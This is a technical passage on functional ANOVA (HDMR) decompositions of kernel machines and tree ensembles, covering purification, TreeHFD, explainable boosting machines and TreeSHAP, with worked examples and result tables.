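The two distributions can differ greatly. ORCA with Legendre polynomials attributes the score x₁x₂ entirely to the interaction. But if a few outliers set the lower end of each input's range at −1 and almost all the data are spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1, the main effects account for about six sevenths of the variance over the data, as in the earlier product example.

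The choice of polynomials also affects comparisons between machines. Soto-Larrosa and colleagues trained five machines on the same 200 points, arranged in two interleaved spirals, and obtained test accuracies of 97 to 99 percent. The interaction share was 0.87 with Chebyshev polynomials, 0.80 with Legendre polynomials and 0.70 with a Gegenbauer family. They interpret such differences as reflecting the machines' internal structure. But the shares for the three families are also computed under different distributions, in which x has variance 1/2, 1/3 and 1/7. Under these distributions, the same function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ would have interaction shares of 0.20, 0.14 and 0.07, the same order as for the spirals. Computing all the shares under one distribution would separate this effect from differences in the machines' structure.

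Their application to medical data raises further problems. They used six measurements of the pelvis and lower spine from 310 patients to separate normal from abnormal cases. Cross-validation on 207 patients selected n = 2 from 5,070 settings. The machine then classified 83.5 percent of the other 103 patients correctly, compared with 68 percent for always predicting the larger class. Components of three or more variables accounted for 80 percent of the squared norm, and single-variable components accounted for 6 percent.

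These figures do not show that the diagnosis depends mainly on complex interactions. Of the 728 features other than the constant, 656 combine at least three variables, so these components would get 90 percent even if all coefficients were equal. The machine therefore gave the low orders somewhat more than an equal share. The inputs are also strongly dependent. Pelvic incidence is geometrically the sum of pelvic tilt and sacral slope, both also inputs, but ORCA's distribution lets all three vary independently and so puts almost all its weight on combinations of values that no patient could have.

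Part of this is easy to correct because ORCA's kernel is a product kernel, so the closed form at the start of this section applies to it. Computing the averages m_ij from the observed values of each input replaces the polynomials' distribution with the inputs' own, although it still treats the inputs as independent.

### Exact Shapley values for product kernels

The recursion for sums of products also speeds up the calculation of Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs. Given an HDMR, an input's Shapley value is its main effect plus its share of every interaction it belongs to, with each interaction divided equally among its inputs. Calculating this directly requires all 2^d components. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that computes the values exactly for Gaussian processes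 with zero-mean kernels, in time proportional to n·d². In tests with 500 training points and 30 explained test cases for each number of inputs, direct calculation took over 2,600 seconds with 22 inputs, while the new method took 0.62 seconds with 22 inputs and a few seconds with 100.

*Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (Mohammadi, Chau and Muandet, 2025) proposes PKeX-Shapley for machines that already have an ordinary product kernel. The method computes all d Shapley values in time proportional to n·d² and does not need an input distribution. In tests with 50 inputs, it took about two seconds per case, while methods that sampled 500 sets of inputs took roughly 30 seconds.

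PKeX-Shapley removes a variable by setting its kernel factor to 1, so its components are products of k_j − 1 instead of the zero-mean r_ij and are not the HDMR components. A Gaussian factor equals 1 only when x_j matches the training point, so removing x_j amounts to moving it to a different value for each training point. At the top of the bump in the worked example, PKeX-Shapley gives both variables a Shapley value of 0, while the HDMR gives each 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. The same kind of recursion computes the HDMR values if it replaces the removed factor with m_ij instead of 1. This requires an input distribution, which PKeX-Shapley does not, but hardly changes the computation.

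### Explaining the machine or retraining it

An analyst with a trained Gaussian-kernel machine can decompose it in closed form or train a new machine with a separable kernel. If someone must account for decisions the trained machine has already made, only the closed form is suitable, because a new machine's components would not explain those decisions. The closed form leaves every prediction unchanged, but much of the variance may lie in components with too many variables to plot.

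Retraining lets the analyst rule out those components in advance. This can also improve accuracy when the true function has only low-order components. Ginsbourger and colleagues simulated functions of 30 variables and fitted Gaussian processes to 500 points from each. They scored predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is equivalent to predicting zero everywhere. On functions with interactions of at most two variables, a kernel with the same limit scored 0.70, while the full Gaussian kernel scored 0.33. On functions simulated from the full Gaussian kernel, no kernel scored above 0.06.

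Ginsbourger and colleagues prove that if a kernel has no component for a set of variables, the fitted function has none either, whatever the data. A small interaction in a retrained machine is therefore informative only if the kernel allowed that interaction. Before replacing the old machine, the analyst should compare the two on held-out data and check whether raising the limit on interaction order improves the new one.

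## Regrouping and purifying the trees of an ensemble

A tree ensemble needs no feature map, because its prediction is already a finite sum of constants on boxes. Each box restricts only a few variables, so we can group the boxes by the variables they restrict and add their constants into one table per set of variables. The tables reproduce the model exactly, but they are not yet its HDMR components. Purification moves the lower-order part of each table into the tables for smaller sets of variables.

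### From leaves to tables

An input reaches a leaf of a tree by passing a series of splits, and the leaf's box depends only on the variables in those splits. Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues (2024), in *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning*, therefore write the whole ensemble as one sum over leaves:

f(x) = Σₘ vₘ · ∏ 1(aₘⱼ ≤ xⱼ < bₘⱼ), with the product over the variables j in Sₘ

Here vₘ is the value of leaf m times the weight of its tree, Sₘ is the set of variables on the path to the leaf, and aₘⱼ and bₘⱼ are the limits that the splits set for xⱼ. If a path splits on the same variable several times, the limits are those of the interval that satisfies all of these splits.

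All leaves with the same set Sₘ go into the same table. A variable with N split points has N + 1 intervals, so its table is a list of N + 1 numbers. The table for a pair is a grid. With 100 split points per variable, a pair has 10,201 cells, a triple about a million and a set of four about 104 million. Because the tables grow this quickly, Yang and colleagues stop at three variables.

When we sort leaf by leaf, the maximum depth of the trees limits the order of the interactions, because a path with d splits involves at most d variables. Trees with a single split give only main effects, and trees of depth two add pairwise interactions. Bastian and Rabitz instead sort whole trees by all the variables each tree uses, which can give larger sets of variables. For example, a tree may split first on x₁, then on x₂ in one branch and x₃ in the other. This tree uses three variables, although each leaf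 depends on only two.

### Same predictions, different tables

Consider a model of two yes-or-no inputs that predicts 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise, the logical AND. Ensemble A does this with a single tree, which splits on x₁ and then, where x₁ = 1, on x₂. Ensemble B has two trees. The first predicts 1 whenever x₂ = 1. The second corrects it by subtracting 1 where x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. Regrouping gives these tables, with every table not shown equal to zero:

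| x₁, x₂ | Prediction | A: pair | B: x₂ alone | B: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Ensembles A and B are the same function, and they appear to have different effects only because their trees split in a different order. A appears to have no main effects and a positive interaction, while B appears to have a strong main effect of x₂, no main effect of x₁ and a negative interaction.

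*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example with four versions of one function. One version's interaction table has a single non-zero cell, like AND, another's has three, like OR, and a third's has two on a diagonal, like exclusive or. The problem also occurs in real models. Lengerich and colleagues trained an ensemble on Californian house prices, and its raw table for latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this error.

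### The purification algorithm

Purification needs a weight for every cell of a table, equal to the probability that the inputs fall in it. The algorithm of Lengerich and colleagues then works down from the largest sets of variables:

1. Take a table for a set u and choose one of its variables, xᵢ.
2. Fix the other variables in u and compute the weighted mean of the cells along xᵢ. For a pair, this is the mean of a row or a column.
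3. Subtract this mean from those cells and add it to the matching cell of the table for u without xᵢ. Do this for every combination of the other variables.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other variables in u.
5. Start again with the first variable, since the later subtractions may have disturbed the earlier means. Stop when every mean is zero or smaller than a chosen tolerance.
6. Go on to the next lower order. At the end, subtract the mean of each main effect and add it to the constant.

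Every subtraction has a matching addition, so the predictions never change. When the means in step 5 reach zero, each component averages to zero over any one of its variables given the others. This constraint defines the HDMR, so if the decomposition is unique, all ensembles with the same predictions end up with the same components.

The weighted mean in step 2 is the sum of each value times its weight, divided by the total weight of the row or column. The formula in the paper's main text omits the division, though the proof includes it. Without the division, each step would remove only part of the mean.

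### AND under two input distributions

Suppose first that all four combinations of inputs have probability 1/4. The pair table of ensemble A has row means 0 and 1/2. After these are subtracted, the column means are −1/4 and 1/4, and subtracting those completes the purification. The constant is 1/4, each main effect is 1/4 when its input is 1 and −1/4 when its input is 0, and the interaction is 1/4 where the inputs match and −1/4 where they differ. The four parts sum to 1 at (1, 1) and to 0 at the other three points.

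Now let the inputs usually agree, with probability 0.4 each for (0, 0) and (1, 1), and 0.1 each for the other two. One pass is no longer enough:

| After | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | Effect of x₁ from 0 to 1 | Effect of x₂ from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Row means, pass 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Column means, pass 1 | 0.16 | −0.16 | −0.64 | 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
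| Row means, pass 2 | 0.064 | −0.256 | −0.544 | 0.136 | 0.608 | 0.32 |
| Column means, pass 2 | 0.122 | −0.314 | −0.486 | 0.078 | 0.608 | 0.435 |
| Limit | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The constant is now 0.4 and the main effects are still ±0.25, but the interaction is 0.1 where the inputs match and −0.4 where they differ. In the row x₁ = 1, for example, the weighted sum is 0.1 × (−0.4) + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0, as the constraint requires.

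Under equal weights, the variance of f is 3/16 and the interaction's variance is 1/16, or 1/3 of the total. Under the second distribution, these variances are 0.24 and 0.04, so the interaction's share is 1/6. The main effects account for the other 0.20, of which 0.075 comes from the covariance between them. The interaction matters less because the inputs now agree in 80 percent of cases, and in those cases the constant and main effects alone are close to f. They give 0.9 at (1, 1), where f is 1, and −0.1 at (0, 0), where f is 0.

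The example also shows the risk of stopping early. After one pass, x₁ seems to have two and a half times the effect of x₂, only because the algorithm processed x₁ first. InterpretML, an open-source library with a version of this algorithm, lets users set a tolerance to save time. According to the library's documentation page *purify*, the function can process the table in random order to avoid favouring one dimension.

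### How fast purification converges

Lengerich and colleagues prove that one pass is enough when the weights are equal along the rows or columns of a table. One pass is also enough when the inputs are independent. For general weights, they state in their second theorem that the unpurified part, measured by the weighted size of the remaining row and column means, halves at each iteration. The number of iterations would then grow only logarithmically with the required accuracy.

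For pair tables, the algorithm converges geometrically unless some function of one input is perfectly correlated with some function of the other, but the rate of one half does not hold for strongly dependent inputs. After the first pass, each full pass multiplies the remaining means by at most the square of the largest correlation between a function of x₁ and a function of x₂. For two binary inputs, this factor is their squared correlation, which is 0.6² = 0.36 in the example above. With weights of 0.49 on the matching cells and 0.01 on the others, the factor is 0.96², so each full pass leaves 92 percent of the remaining means. Reducing them to 1 percent then takes 57 passes, compared with seven if each pass halved them.

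In simulations with random tables, Lengerich and colleagues found that the first iteration moved almost all of the unpurified part. However, they drew the cell weights independently, which makes the rows and columns of a large table only weakly dependent. Even 57 passes take little time on a small table, but an analyst with strongly correlated inputs should check the remaining means rather than rely on a fixed number of passes.

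### Where the weights come from

Purifying a table requires only the joint distribution of the variables in that table. An ensemble of depth two therefore needs only a two-way histogram for each pair of variables, not an estimate of the joint density of all the inputs. Still, *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* treats the need for a known input distribution as the method's main limitation, since analysts usually have only a sample.

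Lengerich and colleagues consider three sets of weights. Uniform weights are the same for every cell, empirical weights are proportional to the number of training cases in each cell, and Laplace weights are the sum of the two. Uniform weights count narrow and wide intervals equally, so the decomposition depends on where the trees split. They also give impossible combinations of values as much weight as common ones. Empirical weights follow the data but are sparse in fine tables. A grid of 200 by 200 intervals has 40,000 cells, so 5,000 cases leave at least 35,000 of them empty. In very fine tables, the main effects can absorb the whole interaction, as they can when a basis has too many single-variable functions.

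The strength of the purified main effects varied considerably with the choice of weights in the additive models and boosted ensembles that Lengerich and colleagues trained on data about defendants in Broward County, Florida. Some models predicted whether a defendant would reoffend, and others predicted the risk score from COMPAS, a commercial system that courts use in bail decisions. The paper is inconsistent about whether any effects also changed sign, and a sign change would matter a great deal in an audit for bias.

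The pattern was similar in MIMIC-III, a data set of intensive-care patients, where the models predicted death during the hospital stay. In a model that fits main effects first, the curve for age hardly changed, whatever the weights. But the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, changed significantly even in that model, because this variable was in many interactions. Near a value of 50, different weights could lead to different interpretations of the risk. Some purified curves were also rougher than the originals. Since purification does not change the model, the roughness must have been in the interaction tables already.

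### Apparent and purified interactions in earlier work

Purification can also change the interpretation of a simulation study. Lengerich and colleagues re-examined a 2016 study in which Wright, Ziegler and König tested whether random forests detect interactions between genetic variants. Its artificial data sets included "interaction only", which used x₁x₂ (AND for binary inputs), "redundant", which used x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ (OR for binary inputs), and "synergistic", which used x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂.

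Under equal weights, all three have interactions of the same size, ±0.25, with the sign reversed for OR, but their main effects differ. Going from 0 to 1 in either variable adds 0.5 in the first two cases and 1.5 in the third, so the "interaction only" data also contain two main effects. Lengerich and colleagues suggest that, among interactions of equal strength, forests more readily find those whose variables have strong main effects, whereas the original results seemed to show that forests are poor at finding interactions.

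Whether a model has interactions also depends on the scale of its output. The product x₁x₂ has an interaction, but its logarithm, log x₁ + log x₂, has none. Boosted classifiers usually add their trees on the log-odds scale, so their tables describe interactions on that scale. A model without interactions in the log odds can still have them in the predicted probability.

### Combining ensembles of different depths

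Bastian and Rabitz had computed HDMR for trees in a different way in 2018. Their method treats groups of trees as basis functions and then follows the same procedure as for kernel features:

1. Train several boosted ensembles on the same data, each with a different maximum depth.
2. In each ensemble, add up the trees that use the same set of variables.
3. Combine all these sums by least squares, with a penalty on the squared coefficients. Cross-validation sets the strength of the penalty.
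4. Orthogonalise these functions with QR decomposition, one set of variables at a time.
5. Solve A ν = β, with the coefficients from step 3 in β.

This version puts the coefficients into β before solving, so it avoids the error in the printed equations for kernel machines.

Regrouping differs from purification in two ways. First, step 3 gives each group of trees a new coefficient, so the components describe a new combined model and don't explain the decisions of an ensemble already in use. Second, the basis is very small. With three ensembles, each variable has at most three functions of its own, and step 4 makes the interactions orthogonal only to those functions and their combinations. Purification removes from a table everything that any function of one variable can express on that variable's intervals. The depth-one ensemble helps because it ensures that the basis contains some single-variable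 functions.

Bastian and Rabitz tested the method on the Ishigami function, whose exact components are known. They drew 5,000 points, trained ensembles of 1,000 trees each and repeated the experiment 50 times. The table gives the average share of variance, including covariances, with standard deviations of about 0.01 or less.

| Component | True share | Depth 1 | Depths 1 and 2 | Depths 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
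| x₁ | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| x₂ | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 0.24 | – | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| all three | 0 | – | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The main effects of x₁ and x₂ are accurate, but the interaction is too small by about a fifth. Most of the missing share appears as a main effect of x₃, which should be zero. Overfitting is a likely reason. Single-variable functions can explain at most 0.756 of this function's variance, yet the depth-one ensemble has a total of 0.78, so it must have fitted some chance patterns in the sample. For a tree that uses only x₃, the interaction with x₁ acts as noise, and 1,000 trees can fit some of it.

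The estimated curves were jagged, so Bastian and Rabitz smoothed the main effects by projecting them onto a few sine and cosine waves. They also compared HDMR with a common importance score, which measures the share of samples that each variable's splits affect. To score a variable with HDMR, they added up every component containing it, then scaled the totals to sum to 1. For the ensembles of depths one to three, x₃ was the most important variable by the common score, at 0.40. HDMR gave it 0.20, the lowest of the three variables and equal to the exact value.

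Random forests did much worse than boosting. Bastian and Rabitz report that changing the number of trees, their depth or the sample size did not seem to help. They show this only in plots, without variance shares or prediction errors for the forests, so it is unclear how much of the failure came from the forests' predictions and how much from the decomposition.

### Explainable boosting machines

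Another approach is to fit separate functions for main effects and interactions from the start. The best-known example is the explainable boosting machine, which InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine* describes as an additive model that boosts trees on one variable at a time and detects interactions automatically.

Training cycles through the variables, adding one small tree at a time. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning*, a 2025 introduction to the method that applies it to satellite images of storms, explains that this rotation helps with inputs that may be linearly dependent. It adds that, after the main effects, the algorithm ranks pairs of variables by how much interaction it detects in the residuals, and the number of pairs to include is chosen by cross-validation. The algorithm does not automatically add interactions among three or more variables.

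Fitting main effects first leaves less for the pair functions to absorb, but the blood urea nitrogen curve shows that they still need to be purified after fitting.

A boosted ensemble of depth two has the same form as an explainable boosting machine with pairs, since both are sums of step functions of one and two variables. Yang and colleagues compared the two on several data sets, with ten repetitions each. The first was a simulated function of ten independent inputs, only two of which interact:

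| Data | Measure | Depth-two ensemble | Explainable boosting machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated function | Error (lower is better) | 0.509 | 0.603 |
| Bicycle rentals | Error (lower is better) | 0.413 | 0.417 |
| Simulated credit decisions | Ranking score (higher is better) | 0.754 | 0.753 |

The ordinary ensemble was clearly better on the simulated function and about equal on the others. In the simulation, it used almost all 45 possible pairs, while the explainable boosting machine used about five. An additive neural network with pairs had a lower error on the same data, 0.149, because the true function is smooth and step functions can only approximate it. The results suggest accuracy is not a strong reason to prefer either tree method. The explainable boosting machine has fewer tables to inspect, while purifying an ordinary ensemble works on existing models.

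### Confidence intervals for the fitted curves

An ordinary explainable boosting machine gives each variable a curve but no statement of its uncertainty, unless the analyst retrains it on many resampled data sets. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, avoid this by averaging the trees instead of adding them. If t is the new tree for a variable in round b and λ is the learning rate, the update is

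new curve = (b − 1)/b · old curve + λ/b · t

Before each update, the algorithm subtracts the tree's mean over the training data to keep each curve centred. As the number of rounds grows, the model converges to kernel ridge regression, with a kernel that measures how often the trees put two inputs in the same leaf. The averaging shrinks the curves by a factor of λ/(1 + λ), and the algorithm reverses this shrinkage at the end. Fang and colleagues prove that the errors of each curve are approximately Gaussian for large samples and use this to compute confidence intervals. They work with the intervals into which each variable is divided, usually a few hundred at most, so computing a confidence interval takes no longer for a larger data set.

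The theory assumes that the true function has no interactions. In that case, the centred curves are also its HDMR main effects, even for dependent inputs. With interactions and dependent inputs, the best additive fit can differ from the HDMR main effects, as in the earlier example x₁x₂ + x₃², so the intervals may not cover those main effects.

### Trees that average to zero

Park, Kong and Kim (2025), in *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model*, build the zero-average condition into each tree. Their method, ANOVA-BART, adapts a Bayesian method called BART, which treats the trees as random and samples many ensembles that fit the data. Each tree in ANOVA-BART has one split point sⱼ for every variable in its set S and the form

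T(x) = β · ∏ (1(xⱼ ≤ sⱼ) + aⱼ · 1(xⱼ > sⱼ)), with the product over j in S

where aⱼ is minus the share of cases with xⱼ ≤ sⱼ, divided by the share with xⱼ > sⱼ. Each factor then averages to zero over its variable. For a binary variable that is 0 in half of all cases, the factor is 1 at 0 and −1 at 1. AND is therefore a constant of 0.25, two single-variable trees with β = −0.25 and one pair tree with β = 0.25.

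The sampling algorithm adds and removes trees and also changes the variables in existing ones, with no fixed limit on the order of interactions. Park and colleagues compared it with BART on seven real data sets, using five random splits of each. ANOVA-BART had the better average score on all seven, though most differences were small relative to their variation. The largest difference was on Madelon, an artificial classification problem with 500 inputs, where ANOVA-BART scored 0.866 and BART scored 0.765 (guessing would score 0.5). Two methods limited to interactions between pairs of variables scored 0.553 and 0.644, and the most important component that ANOVA-BART found combined three variables.

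Park and colleagues also refitted the model to five resampled versions of each of six data sets and measured how much its components changed. On customer-churn data, the instability score was 0.083, compared with 0.730 for an additive neural network without the zero-average condition. On car fuel consumption data, the scores were 0.515 and 0.560. They attribute the difference mainly to the condition, but one model uses trees and the other is a neural network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the condition's effect.

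Like the zero-mean kernels, the condition uses only each variable's own distribution. For AND, ANOVA-BART's components would be the same under both distributions in the worked example, because each input equals 1 with probability 0.5 in both. When the inputs usually agree, the interaction of ±0.25 has a mean of 0.15 instead of 0, so it is not the HDMR component. These trees are also constant on boxes, so an analyst can correct this after training by purifying their tables with joint weights, which gives the HDMR for dependent inputs.

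## Estimating a tree ensemble's decomposition from a data sample

Purification needs a probability for every cell of its tables, but an analyst usually has only a sample, which is too small to fill the tables of a whole ensemble. Clément Bénard proposed the TreeHFD algorithm for this case in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*. It decomposes each tree separately, on a grid coarse enough that most cells contain data, and then adds up the results.

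### The grid of a single tree

The tree's splits on each variable cut that variable's range into intervals, and each cell of the grid combines one interval from every variable. Bénard calls this grid the Cartesian tree partition. A tree with three split points on x₁ and two on x₂ has six leaves, but its grid has 4 × 3 = 12 cells, because each split runs across the whole input space instead of stopping at the edge of its branch.

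Each component takes one value per cell. In this example, the main effects have 4 and 3 values, the interaction has 12, and the constant has 1, for a total of 20 unknowns.

Working tree by tree keeps the tables far smaller than those of a whole ensemble. A single tree of depth six has at most 63 splits, shared among all its variables. If two variables have ten split points each, their table has 121 cells, and a sample of 5,000 cases averages about 41 per cell.

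### The least-squares problem

Let g be the prediction of one tree, multiplied by its weight in the ensemble. TreeHFD looks for components h_u that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ (g(x⁽ⁱ⁾) − Σ_u h_u(x⁽ⁱ⁾))² + Σ_u Σ_j Σ_A p_A · (mean of h_u over the cases in A)²

The first part measures the components' error in reproducing the tree on the n sample cases. The second part measures violations of hierarchical orthogonality. In the second part, j runs over the variables in u, A runs over the grid cells of the remaining variables in u, and p_A is the share of cases in A. For a pair, the violations are the row and column means that purification removes. For a main effect, no variables remain, so A is the whole sample and the term is the squared mean of the effect.

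Every term is the square of a linear expression in the unknown values, so this is an ordinary least-squares problem. Its coefficients come from counting the cases in each cell.

The logical AND from the previous section shows that the equations determine the components. Suppose the sample has four cases each at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and one each at (0, 1) and (1, 0). The nine unknowns are the constant, two values for each main effect and four values for the interaction. Matching the tree's output at the four points gives four equations, and requiring each main effect to have zero mean gives two more. Requiring the interaction to have zero mean in each row and column gives another four, but one of these follows from the other three. That leaves nine independent equations, and solving them gives the components in one step, whereas purification approached them over repeated passes.

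TreeHFD solves one such problem for each tree. The ensemble's main effect of x₁ is the sum of the trees' main effects of x₁, and likewise for every other component.

### Empty cells

Every leaf contains at least one training case, but the grid is finer than the leaves, so some grid cells may be empty. The value in an empty cell does not affect the loss, and TreeHFD copies it from the largest neighbouring cell that contains data.

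If we remove the case at (0, 1) from the AND sample, the row x₁ = 0 of the interaction has data only at (0, 0), so the value there must be zero for the row mean to be zero. The column x₂ = 1 has data only at (1, 1), so the value there must also be zero, and then so must the value at (1, 0). The interaction disappears, x₁ has no effect, and x₂ alone reproduces the tree. The decomposition now describes the model only where there are data. It is correct for the remaining nine cases, since AND equals x₂ in all of them, but at (0, 1) the components add up to 1 while the tree predicts 0.

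### The limit to pairs and the settings for deep trees

TreeHFD considers only sets of variables that occur together on a path from the root to a leaf and, by default, only sets of at most two variables. The documentation of treehfd, Bénard's Python package for models trained with the boosting library XGBoost, describes only two options, main effects alone or main effects with pairs.

Leaving out higher-order components can change the ones that remain. A component of x₁, x₂ and x₃ is uncorrelated with every function of two of these variables, so leaving it out doesn't affect the other components in a tree that uses only those three. If the tree also uses x₄, the missing component may be correlated with functions of x₄, and the fit can then assign part of it to pairs that contain x₄. This effect is likely to be small when the missing components have little variance, so the residual is worth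 checking.

The computation grows linearly with the number of cases but exponentially with the depth of the trees. This is rarely a problem for boosted trees. One run with 5,000 cases and 100 trees took less than a minute on an ordinary computer. Random forests usually have much deeper trees, so Bénard provides two settings for them. One removes all splits below a chosen depth and averages the tree's predictions within each merged cell. The other takes sets of variables only from the first few levels of the tree. Removing splits changes the model, so the analyst should compare the pruned forest's predictions with the original ones.

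For a boosted classifier, the method decomposes the score on the log-odds scale, with one decomposition per class if there are more than two.

### What the theorems guarantee

Bénard assumes that the inputs lie in a bounded box and that their density stays between two positive constants. Each tree then has exactly one decomposition that is constant on the grid cells and satisfies the orthogonality constraints averaged over those cells. Assuming a bounded box restricts little, since a tree is constant beyond its outermost splits. Bénard argues that the density may be zero in places, because every leaf contains a training case. But the proof needs data in every grid cell, and the AND example has an empty cell even though every leaf contains data.

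For a fixed tree, TreeHFD's estimates converge to this decomposition as the sample grows. The theorem requires that the sample be independent of the training data and that the limit on interaction order and both depth settings equal the depth of the trees. Neither condition holds in common practice. XGBoost's default depth is six, but the package only estimates interactions between pairs of variables, and according to its documentation, users should supply the training data. The evidence for the method as people use it therefore comes mainly from experiments.

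The decomposition is also sparse, in that the higher-order components are zero if every tree can be written using only lower-order functions. Each tree's decomposition gives zero components to the same variables as interventional Shapley values, which use marginal averages. Bénard calls this shared property "causal variable selection", but the theorem concerns only which inputs a tree's function depends on, not what causes the outcome. Observational Shapley values, which use conditional averages, can give an effect to an input that the model ignores.

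Orthogonality is exact within each tree but only approximate for the ensemble. For example, suppose a tree predicts 1 when x₁ and x₂ are both positive and 0 otherwise, and the inputs are standard Gaussian with correlation 1/2. Both inputs are positive in a third of cases and both are negative in another third. TreeHFD's interaction is 1/6 where the signs match and −1/3 where they differ. This averages to zero over all cases with x₁ > 0, but generally not at a single value of x₁. The average is about −0.08 just above x₁ = 0 and about 0.10 at x₁ = 2. This variation does not correlate the interaction with the tree's own main effect of x₁, which is constant for x₁ > 0. But a second tree that splits at x₁ = 1 has a main effect that changes within that range, and the first tree's interaction can be correlated with it.

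Bénard bounds this covariance by a multiple of the largest change in the input density within any grid cell, so the bound shrinks as the cells get smaller. A similar bound on the distance to the HDMR of the true regression function adds the ensemble's prediction error to the effect of the coarse grid.

### A test with known components

Bénard drew 5,000 points from six Gaussian inputs with variance 1 and a correlation of 1/2 between every pair. The outcome was

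sin(2πx₁) + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + noise

so x₅ and x₆ have no effect. The HDMR of each product is the one derived earlier for correlated Gaussian inputs, with main effects of 0.4(x² − 1) and the remainder as the interaction. Bénard trained an XGBoost model with 100 trees, then decomposed it with TreeHFD and with TreeSHAP, a widely used algorithm for Shapley values of tree ensembles that can also separate main effects from pairs. The table gives the mean squared error of each component on new data, averaged over ten repetitions. The variance of the exact component is there for scale.

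| Component | Variance | TreeHFD error | TreeSHAP error |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| x₂ | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| x₃ | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| x₄ | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| x₅ and x₆, each | 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| x₃ and x₄ | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.27 |

TreeHFD's error is less than 10 percent of the component's variance for every nonzero component. This includes the model's own error. The model explained 90 percent of the outcome's variance, and noise accounted for about 5 percent. TreeSHAP's errors for the two interactions are 78 and 60 percent of each interaction's variance, not much better than reporting no interaction.

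Beyond about 1,000 points, more data helped only TreeHFD. Its total error over all components fell from 1.94 with 100 points to 0.55 with 1,000 and 0.14 with 10,000. TreeSHAP's fell from 2.38 with 100 points to 1.26 with 1,000, but was 1.27 with 10,000. Tree depth had little effect on TreeHFD, whose total error was between 0.19 and 0.34 for depths two to seven.

Random forests gave worse results, as they had for Bastian and Rabitz. With forests limited to depth ten, TreeHFD's error was 0.15 for the main effect of x₁ and 0.29 for the interaction of x₃ and x₄. Bénard attributes this to forests choosing splits one variable at a time.

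An explainable boosting machine came about as close to the HDMR as TreeHFD did on most components, although it used 25,000 boosting rounds. But it gave small effects to x₅ and x₆, and they remained even with more data. With 40,000 points, the combined error for these two inputs was 0.025, compared with 0.00055 for TreeHFD.

### Why TreeSHAP comes close to the HDMR

TreeSHAP is meant to estimate Shapley values, not the HDMR. Applying the inclusion–exclusion formula to marginal averages gives the decomposition behind interventional Shapley values, and conditional averages give the observational one. Bénard compared TreeSHAP's output with all three targets:

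| Target | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₁ and x₂ | x₃ and x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDMR | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Interventional | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Observational | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

The output is nearest to the HDMR for every component except the main effect of x₂. Bénard reports this as an empirical finding and leaves the theory to future work, but the way TreeSHAP computes its averages suggests an explanation. According to *QuadraSHAP* (2026), the usual, path-dependent version follows the tree's splits on the inputs it holds fixed. At the other splits, it averages over the branches, weighting each by its probability.

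Suppose a tree computes the AND of x₁ and x₂, splitting on x₁ first, and the two inputs agree in 80 percent of cases. If only x₁ is fixed, TreeSHAP follows the split on x₁. Where x₁ = 1, it then averages over the split on x₂ using the probabilities among cases that reached it, 0.8 and 0.2. The average prediction rises from 0 to 0.8 as x₁ goes from 0 to 1, which is the conditional result. If only x₂ is fixed, TreeSHAP averages over the split on x₁ with probabilities of 0.5 each, and the average prediction rises from 0 to 0.5 as x₂ goes from 0 to 1, which is the marginal result. For a tree that computes the same function but splits on x₂ first, TreeSHAP gives an increase of 0.5 for x₁ and 0.8 for x₂. TreeHFD gives an increase of 0.5 for both variables in either tree.

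TreeSHAP's output for a whole ensemble should therefore be a blend of marginal and conditional results, and HDMR main effects can also lie between the two, as in the earlier Gaussian example. A rough calculation for x₃ in the simulated test supports this explanation. For the product x₃x₄ alone, an equal blend gives a main effect of −0.25 + 0.25(x₃² − 1). Its mean squared error would be 0.11 against the HDMR, 0.19 against the interventional target and 0.56 against the observational one, compared with measured errors of 0.13, 0.24 and 0.51.

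TreeSHAP is close to the HDMR but is not a reliable estimate of it, because its values depend on the order of the splits. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, prove that two trees with identical predictions can receive different path-dependent values, and that these values need not converge to the interventional ones even with unlimited data. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) gives an example of two such trees that produce opposite rankings of the inputs. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) attributes the problem to an implicit assumption that the splitting variables are independent of the others.

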